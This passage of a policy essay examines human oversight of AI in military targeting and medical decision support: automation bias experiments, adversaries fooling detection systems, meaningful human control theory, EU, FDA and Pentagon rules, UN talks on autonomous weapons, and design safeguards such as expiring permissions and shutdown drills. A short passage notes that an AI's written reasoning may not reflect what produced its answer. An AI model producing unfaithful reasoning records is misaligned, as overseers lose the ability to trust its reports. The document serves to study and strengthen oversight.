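People sometimes notice when an algorithm is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to an American child-protection agency while a software fault was making some risk scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

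In the best-known military example, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. One success does not show how often officers would get this right, but when an error could start a nuclear war, even a small chance of catching it matters a great deal.

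Better systems would weaken this reply to the accuracy argument because they would handle more conditions, but it would still apply as long as armies and hospitals meet conditions that nobody has tested.

### When an enemy wants the system to fail

An enemy can look for an AI system's mistakes and cause them on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines tried to get past a system trained to detect approaching people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, though a human sentry would probably have noticed a moving box.

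Average accuracy does not measure this risk. If one image in 1,000 fools the software, an enemy who learns what kind of image works can show it that kind every time. The enemy can also test tricks on a captured copy of the software until one works, which is not possible with a particular officer.

People are easy to deceive too, as the Allies showed with inflatable tanks before the Normandy landings. A future system might be harder to fool than any officer, but a human reviewer would still be useful if different tricks fooled her and she had information the enemy had not also manipulated. The case for human review therefore depends less on the system's accuracy than on whether people and machines fail in different ways.

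### When one error happens everywhere

Suppose 1,000 officers each make one targeting decision in a war, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 50 decisions will be wrong, and almost never more than 75. Now suppose one program makes all 1,000 decisions and has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes every one of them wrong. The average is still 50 wrong decisions per war, but in one war out of 20, all 1,000 will be wrong.

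If a flaw in an AI system would cause 1,000 wrong strikes, a person who recognises it after 20 and stops the system prevents the other 980. She must be able to stop the whole system, but she may not need to be good at overriding individual decisions. An armed force could therefore reasonably restrict individual overrides while giving many people the power to stop the system.

Human errors can also spread. Every officer who relied on the same outdated label for the Minab school would have made the same mistake. Software has an advantage because engineers can correct a known flaw in every copy at once. A more accurate program would have fewer flaws, but armies and hospitals would probably trust it with more decisions, so each remaining flaw could do more damage.

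### Responsibility for killing

Some objections to automated killing are about responsibility rather than error rates. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for deaths in war. He thinks that if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it would be unfair to blame its programmers or its commander, and pointless to blame the machine. Accuracy still matters to this argument, because a better weapon would cause fewer deaths for which no one could fairly be held responsible, and a perfect one would cause none.

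The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing a person is justified only if a human being has considered the decision. On this view, being killed by a machine would wrong a person even if the machine always selected the right target, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life.

However, if autonomous weapons really did kill half as many civilians, rejecting them on Asaro's grounds would mean accepting deaths that an army could have avoided. A family living near a target might well prefer the more accurate weapon, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Asaro's argument also does not support an officer who approves each target in seconds, since he, like the machine, has not considered the decision. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because no one is inside them.

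## What counts as meaningful human control in theory and in law

An officer who approves each target in seconds is formally in charge of the attack, but most people would hesitate to say that he controls it. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" for the kind of control he lacks. The UK government had promised to keep its weapons under human control, and the group wanted ministers to explain what they meant. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 meaningful human control was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

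In a 2016 briefing for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that it is unacceptable for a weapon to apply force without any human control, and that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not count as human control. They concluded that control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

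Liu and Xu find that meaningful human control has broad support as an ideal but no agreed definition and no place in existing humanitarian law. The vagueness probably helped the term spread, since a government could endorse it without giving up any particular weapon.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

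Fischer illustrates the theory with a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of controls. The learner turns right, as the instructor wants. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. She could not have changed where the car went, but she guided it there herself, for her own reasons. For Fischer and Ravizza, this "guidance control" is enough to make her responsible. An account of meaningful human control built on their theory therefore does not strictly require anyone to be able to stop the system.

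Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an army wants to spare civilians, the arrival of civilians at a target must change what the system does. The "system" includes the staff and procedures around the machine.

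Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to steer has no control at the moment of the crash, but we can trace responsibility back to his decision to drink before driving. Responsibility for what an automatic weapon does may similarly trace back to the commander who switched it on. This partly answers Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a weapon does, because a weapon fails the tracing condition if no one meets these requirements.

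In the second invented case, the officer's screen recommends a strike on a house that three families have moved into. The software weighs phone signals and vehicle movements, so the families' arrival does not change its recommendation. The officer could catch this by checking recent pictures, but finding them takes twenty minutes and his aircraft can stay for only six. Tracking fails because the strike will go ahead whether the house contains fighters or families.

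Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no procedure for measuring tracking, but an armed force could measure it roughly by taking 100 target files, adding evidence to each that families have moved in, and counting how many strikes its software and staff cancel. This officer's unit would cancel almost none.

The tracing condition may still be met. The officer does not know how old the phone data are, so he may not understand enough to answer for the strike. But his commander may know exactly what the software gets wrong and that the reviewers have no time to correct it, and may accept responsibility for both problems. The army then has someone to hold responsible, but it still lacks meaningful control, because the theory requires both conditions to be met.

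Under the same account, a weapon can count as controlled even if nobody has time to supervise it. A ship's automatic gun fires because a missile is approaching, the same reason the crew would have for firing, and the captain who switches it on knows what it does. That fits the common view that such guns are under control. A critic could object that a machine would then count as controlled even if nobody could stop it when it went wrong. Defenders can reply that a machine that goes wrong has stopped responding to the right reasons, so it no longer meets the tracking condition. That reply is correct by definition, but it doesn't help a crew decide beforehand whether to install an off switch.

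The account also requires first deciding whose reasons are relevant. A commander can have good reasons to destroy a bridge while a nearby family has good reasons to want it left alone. According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised the whole concept of meaningful human control as too subjective and ambiguous to put into practice.

### What the person overseeing the system needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024) start from the individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer can do this effectively only with four things:

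- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to knowledge about the situation
- self-control, meaning the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out
- intentions that fit the role

The table applies these conditions to the officer and to two other people in similar trouble.

| Overseer | Causal power | Access to knowledge | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
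|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with six minutes to approve a strike | Yes, because his refusal stops it | No, because the check takes twenty minutes | Doubtful under pressure | Doubtful if he mainly wants to satisfy his commander |
| Doctor on a night shift with a wrong dose on her screen | Limited, because she needs a colleague's agreement | Yes, if she opens the patient's record | Doubtful if she is exhausted | Yes |
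| Pilot whose drone has lost its radio link | No | No, because the video has gone | Yes | Yes |

The officer's main problem is access to knowledge. A better "reject" button would add to the causal power he already has. Seeing the date of the phone data would help him more, because he would at least know that he ought to be worried.

Fitting intentions are a separate requirement from skills and powers because a reviewer can be well informed, alert and free to refuse, and still see her job as keeping the approvals moving. The alleged nH Predict target could have encouraged that attitude.

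Sterz and colleagues also link the conditions to blame, arguing that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The officer without access to knowledge is therefore not fully responsible for the deaths in the house, even though his name is on the approval. He would be more to blame if he could have asked for a delay and chose not to. By this standard, the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones take more blame than they deserve.

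The gun that the tracking and tracing account could approve looks worse under this one. Nobody on the ship can oversee an individual shot during the few seconds it fires, so the crew can only oversee the earlier decision to switch it on. The two accounts are compatible, because one describes control as a property of the whole arrangement and the other describes what a person needs to correct it. But a government that wants to claim that a human is in control could choose whichever account its weapon satisfies.

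Neither account sets a threshold, so a headquarters under time pressure could take "sufficient" power and "suitable" knowledge to mean almost anything. Six minutes may be plenty of time to confirm on live video that a missile launcher is standing in an open field, but far too little to find out who lives in a house. A law could not sensibly set the same review time for both, which is also one of the United States' central arguments against strict international rules.

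### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think the debate has focused on the wrong person. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. As each soldier directs more robots, and the robots do more by themselves, the human role moves from control to command.

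The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander makes decisions and leads, and has responsibility, authority and accountability. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Many Western armies practise "mission command", which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander sets out the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose.

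On this view, the final click in targeting matters less than the decisions that come before it. The commander decides how recent the intelligence must be, how many targets the staff should produce in a day, and what kinds of buildings they may recommend as targets. Several of the failures already described began with such decisions, including the overly broad missile criteria behind the loss of the Tornado. A reviewer who checks each target against the plan, however carefully, will not correct errors in the plan itself.

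The worry is that "command" requires less than "control". Mission command works with people because a lieutenant can understand the purpose of an order, see that the situation has changed, refuse to do something unlawful and stand trial if he does it anyway. A commander who orders him to clear a sector does not need to tell him not to shoot soldiers who are surrendering. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference by answering "Yes and No" to whether a machine can meet several of the principles of mission command.

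If meaningful command required only a clear order, with a clear purpose and a chosen area, almost any deliberate launch would qualify. Drones were reportedly sent to destroy whatever they found near Bakhmut, and that launch would have met all three conditions.

A stronger version would judge commanders on limits that outsiders can check. Suppose civilian vehicles that resemble the target enter each square kilometre at a rate of v per hour. A weapon may search an area of A square kilometres for t hours, and its software mistakes a share q of those vehicles for targets. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then

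v × A × t × q

If one such vehicle appears per square kilometre every two hours, a weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for two hours with a 2 percent error rate will make an average of 0.2 mistaken attacks per mission, or one every five missions. The commander can reduce this to 0.05, or one every twenty missions, by halving both the area and the time, without intervening after launch.

But the commander has to know v and q in advance, and either can change. If families start fleeing along a road in the area and traffic increases twentyfold, the expected number of mistaken attacks in the smaller mission rises from 0.05 to 1. Only a person who can see the road and still stop the weapon can respond to that. Wood is right that limits set before launch can be a real form of control, but they protect people only in the conditions the commander expected.

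### Whether an override has to exist or to work

Rules on human oversight can require that a person has a way to override a system, or that overriding works in practice. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring both. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to override an output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Another article makes the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, responsible for choosing suitable overseers and supporting them.

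The Act does not specify how to demonstrate that this oversight is effective. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that companies enable overseers to remain aware of it. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. Lawmakers can evidently prescribe how a review should take place when they are worried enough. For one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other features, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that two trained people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

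These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. In January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on how it applies them. One criterion is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The company that makes the software should therefore explain in plain language which patient data the software used and how it reached its answer. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify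 for the exemption. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify either, because clinicians may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

This test could help the doctor in the blood thinner example. A program that displays "92 kilograms" next to the recommended dose is more likely to pass than one that shows only the dose and a green tick, and she is more likely to notice the error if she can see the weight. But the FDA's criterion concerns whether a professional could check the recommendation, not whether busy professionals do. It also does not require a way to override the software. The FDA assumes that a doctor can reject advice, which may be untrue in a hospital where a nurse needs permission to dismiss an alert. Software that passes all four criteria is not subject to the FDA's rules for medical devices, so the agency relaxes its own oversight partly because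 it expects a clinician to provide some.

The main policy for American weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), which still treated that version as current in May. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions.

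The Lieber Institute article interprets the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. The directive's own text is less strict, because it treats weapons that an operator can override as only one type of autonomous weapon. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. A weapon without a working override could therefore comply if its limits were strict enough and senior officials approved it.

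The directive is more demanding about evidence. It requires realistic tests of the weapon and procedures that trained operators can follow to switch its functions on and off. Testers therefore have some reason to check whether people can use an override where one exists. But the Pentagon deliberately leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a defensive system against drones, which may need less human input in the moment than an attack drone circling over a city. This flexibility is reasonable, but nothing in the directive entitles an officer who has six minutes to have twenty instead.

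A separate American dispute concerns who may restrict a system's use. The Lieber Institute describes how the AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, but a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

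### What a treaty might require

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Other wording has gradually replaced "meaningful human control" in the talks. The most detailed public draft is the *Rolling text* (2025), negotiated by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The December 2025 version calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it.

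Under that draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without human intervention. They should also restrict its use to military objects. Read literally, this would rule out attacks on soldiers.

The draft is weaker on stopping a weapon after launch. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so a drone with no radio link could comply by using a timer. If soldiers tried to surrender ten minutes into an hour-long mission, nobody could call the drone off, and the timer would not stop it soon enough to help them. Most of these measures are also worded as things states "should" do, although the draft flatly prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can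 anticipate and limit as the law requires.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair called the result "monumental" at a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, and said it included a requirement of control and human judgment. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

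### The positions in Geneva

The United States argues that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters, in distinguishing soldiers from civilians and weighing expected harm. It adds that a fixed standard could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute.

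A standard of "good faith" would change what investigators ask after a bad strike. The officer who approved the attack on the house may have acted in good faith, since nothing on his screen showed that the data were old. Under a standard of control, investigators would also have to ask whether he could have found out.

Russia's delegate said in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. He saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could even make humanitarian law easier to follow. Under this approach, a state could promise human control and then define it as whatever level of control its own weapons allow.

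On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Jurist reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. These governments argue that the laws of war did not anticipate machines choosing targets. They also have a good answer to the American point about fixed thresholds, which is that a treaty can impose a duty without setting a number, as the law of armed conflict already does when it requires attackers to take feasible precautions.

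The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. The conference's Swiss president proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal form open, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks had passed their deadline by Friday evening and that diplomats disagreed about whether positions were converging or entrenched.

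According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the text at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed to the public, but other reports agree on the final result.

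The members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus, but left open whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that it could be viewed less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

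Any one of the 128 members can still block a binding text in 2028, so campaigners have reason to be pessimistic. But the members have a draft to work from, and even a non-binding text could influence what armies write into their manuals.

Even if the December draft became binding, it would not cover the case of the officer with six minutes. The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Software that recommends a house as a target and waits for his approval falls outside that description, however little time he has to think. An army could exempt a weapon from the treaty by adding an approval step that nobody has time to carry out properly. The ordinary laws of war would still apply to the strike.

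## Design features that keep intervention possible

An army can give its officers better screens, more time or a firmer right to refuse without a treaty, and a hospital can do the same for its doctors. Choosing what to change is harder, because a feature that repairs one of the five steps does not strengthen the other four and may weaken one of them, for example by using up time.

NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or in advance), who exercises it (one person or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. The report presents 17 ways to keep control, including design practices and training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). It also stresses that there is no universal solution, according to Nordic Defence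 Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) says it remains unclear how to turn meaningful human control into verifiable design requirements. Most experiments on such features took place in medicine, so armed forces often have to rely on medical evidence.

### Answering before the AI does

Having a doctor record her own answer before she sees the software's can help her notice when the two disagree. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so answering first apparently did not make them better at spotting bad advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

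Whether the AI gives its opinion before or after the clinician may matter less for overall accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, though clinicians working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). A hospital can therefore probably ask its doctors to answer first and still benefit from the AI's advice, but average accuracy does not show which order helps doctors catch more of the AI's errors.

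The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a language model that asks, before its analysis, whether the clinician wants to share an assessment. As the title indicates, sharing one can make the advice better or worse. A model that has received the doctor's answer can no longer check it independently, so the software should store that answer and withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own.

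Some systems check the clinician's decision instead of recommending one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool in Kenyan clinics that marks the clinician's entries as green, yellow or red. Over time, clinicians with the tool got fewer red marks on their first attempt, which suggests they were learning to avoid common mistakes. This design helps clinicians notice errors and keeps them in practice.

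Reviewers still found diagnostic errors in 21 percent of visits that ended with a green mark, compared with 35 percent for yellow and 46 percent for red. The exact figures are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed, but a clinician who stops checking the diagnosis once the mark turns green will miss many errors.

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation takes time. If a doctor handles 60 recommendations in a shift and each answer takes her 30 seconds, she loses half an hour, and she may resent it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before accepting it, but they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. It makes sense to require this step only for decisions that could do serious harm.

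### Why explanations often fail to help

Many proposals for better oversight would have the AI explain its answers so that people can judge whether they make sense. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment testing this idea with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI.

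| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased AI, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and the confidence interval ran from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. Some of the explanations plainly showed that the AI was looking at irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

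Other experiments also found that adding an explanation to an AI suggestion made little difference. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. An AI suggestion moved the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and a suggestion with a list of the factors behind it moved them by 85. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with AI and 88.5 percent with AI and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation could be due to chance. The review rated only 8 of its 51 or so studies as having a low risk of bias, so better explanations may still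 help more.

In the intensive-care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians had four kinds of explanation on screen. They looked at them no more when the recommended dose was unsafe than when it was safe.

People still ask for explanations. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* quotes a pharmacist who, when interviewed about an AI that suggests doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, wanted to know the chance of an overdose and "what that's based on". But whether people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice in the study by Nagendran and colleagues. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* warns that badly used explanations can produce too much trust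 or too little.

An explanation usually describes how the system used its information, but many serious errors are in the information itself. In the blood thinner case, "This dose is based on weight and kidney function" is true but doesn't help the doctor find the error. "This dose is for a patient of 92 kilograms" gives her a fact she can check by looking at the patient. Designers would probably do more good by displaying a few such facts than by describing the model's reasoning.

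Military proposals also rely on explanations. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve readable records of the reasoning steps that an AI writes out before making a recommendation. These records could help investigators after a bad strike, but they are less reliable as a safeguard beforehand, partly because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise this risk, since they also want the Pentagon to buy systems whose reasoning records are faithful. Even a faithful record could take longer to read than the six minutes an officer has.

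### Showing doubt and handing cases back

A system can display how confident it is in each recommendation, so that people know which ones to spend time checking. This works only if the scores are accurate, so that answers marked "90 percent" are right nine times in ten. Even accurate scores may not be enough. In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. In the blood thinner case, a confidence score could do harm, because the software could give a high score to a dose it calculated correctly from the wrong weight.

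The age of the data is more useful there and in the targeting case. "Phone signals: 15 days old" takes one line on the officer's screen and gives him a reason to look again. The age is easy to display, but it can be hard to supply because the databases behind the screen have to record when each fact was last checked.

Designers can also have the system withhold doubtful answers and leave those cases to a person, which should stop wrong advice from misleading anyone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians treating the same three conditions as in the 2023 experiment. On the difficult decisions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw a wrong prediction. When the system hid the prediction and displayed a message that the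 model "defers to you", accuracy rose but stayed below 62 percent.

But clinicians also left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did when working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. All of them had confirmed beforehand that the AI might withhold either a positive or a negative prediction. They may still have taken a missing prediction as a hint that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this illness may be more dangerous than overtreating it.

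A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction. Hospital software would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. It could show doctors some wrong predictions, or hide so many that doctors have to make most diagnoses without its help.

### Making people choose

A pre-filled answer makes agreement the easiest option. Patel and colleagues (2016) studied an American health system that changed its prescribing software to order the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75 to 98 percent. This was a good use of a default, because generics are cheaper and usually just as effective. The same effect would be dangerous if the software pre-filled a dose meant for a different patient.

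For risky decisions, the software can leave the dose field empty and make the doctor select a dose. An officer's screen can give "strike", "do not strike" and "check further" equal prominence, with nothing selected in advance. This makes it slightly easier to notice a problem and much easier to act on a doubt, since refusing takes no more clicks than approving. It also adds work and creates new chances for input errors. A doctor who has to type every dose will occasionally type 520 instead of 52, so a short list of plausible doses is safer than an empty box.

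### Limits on what the system can do

A limit built into a system protects people even if nobody notices an error. Hospitals can block doses above a maximum, and armies can restrict the types of target a weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may operate.

Limits on how long a weapon stays active can be very precise. States are discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention, and a 1996 protocol to that convention sets time limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance. At least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A similar rule for drones could specify minutes instead of days, and testers could check it without agreeing on what human control means.

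The main drawback of a limit is that it also stops actions that are unusual but right. In a 2010 trial, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors gave up the combination after 57 percent of these alerts, versus 14 percent in the comparison group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

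People also get around limits they find inconvenient. Rothschild and colleagues (2005) studied infusion pumps that warn nurses about doses outside a set range. Nurses bypassed the list of safe doses in about a quarter of infusions, and serious medication errors did not fall.

A maximum dose would not help the woman with the blood clot, because her dose is normal for someone of 92 kilograms. The hospital needs a limit that takes account of the patient, such as a rule that blocks a weight-based dose until someone has weighed her that day.

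### Stopping safely

A safe default is what a system does when a link or sensor fails. It fixes the last step of the chain because it works without anyone sending a command. One version for weapons is a permission that expires. The drone keeps going only while it receives a fresh signal from its operator, say every five minutes, and breaks off the attack if the signal does not arrive. In the earlier example of a 20-minute flight without contact, the chance that bystanders arrive while nobody can call off the attack would fall from 28 to about 8 percent. However, an enemy can defeat the drone by jamming the signal for five minutes.

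An abort function needs a complete path from the person cancelling an action to the action itself. In a hospital, that path can run through a bedside scanner, which checks the drug against the current order just before the nurse gives it. If the doctor has cancelled the order, the scan shows this even when the nurse is working from an old printed list. In an American hospital, Poon and colleagues (2010) found errors, excluding timing errors, in 6.8 percent of doses on units with scanning and 11.5 percent on units without it. Scanners stop working when the hospital's computers fail, so the ward also needs a procedure for checking orders by telephone.

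### A second check and a cap on decisions

A second person can repeat the judgement before anyone takes an action that can't be undone. Douglass and colleagues (2018) had nurses give drugs in a simulation, some checking alone and others in pairs. Of those checking alone, 9 percent caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33 percent of the pairs. The experiment was small enough that this difference could be due to chance, and two-thirds of the pairs still missed the error. For the check to be independent, the second nurse has to weigh the patient or calculate the dose herself, not just confirm the first nurse's calculation.

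The same applies if the second checker is another AI that works from the same record. In its *Proposed Policy Positions* on AI in clinical decision support, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) wants humans to review a system's explanations and documentation, rather than leaving this entirely to a second AI. It also wants more human oversight where the potential harm is greater. This is sensible because hospital staff who have to double-check everything will soon check less carefully.

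Limiting how many decisions each person reviews in a day protects the time for each review. American regulations have long limited laboratory staff who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, which gives them nearly five minutes per slide. An armed force could set a similar limit for its targeting staff. Once they reached it, further recommendations would wait or lapse, so a commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more reviewers.

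Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process, but they do not propose a cap on the number of targets. Suppose there are four stages and each careful review takes 15 minutes. At the early pace of the Iran campaign, about 21 targets an hour, 21 people would have to be reviewing targets at all times. Without enough people or a slower pace, operators would probably give each target four quick approvals instead of one.

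Hospitals can also save doctors' time by sending alerts to someone whose job is to deal with them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid-response nurse reviews the AI's warnings before the care team acts on them. Patients got antibiotics sooner after its introduction, although other changes may have contributed. The ward doctor gets fewer interruptions, but the hospital has to pay for the nurse.

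### Practice and shutdown drills

To judge and replace an AI's decisions, people need regular practice without it, but it is less clear which skills they should practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact despite long use of automation. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If medicine is similar, doctors need more practice at working out whether a dose makes sense than at giving injections.

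Switching the AI off for some patients lets doctors practise working without it but may deprive those patients of its benefits, such as the better cancer detection in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Radiologists can instead practise on old scans with known results, which takes working hours but puts no one at risk. Targeting analysts could do the same with past cases, if their service has found out what was in the targeted buildings.

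A shutdown drill tests whether the whole organisation can work without its AI system. On a planned day, a hospital switches the system off and measures how many patients staff can treat, what they cannot find and how long it takes to return to normal. The results show whether the backup procedures work and whether the hospital still employs enough people to use them. Care is slower that day, so a hospital should start with one ward and keep the AI ready to switch back on.

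### Protecting people who refuse

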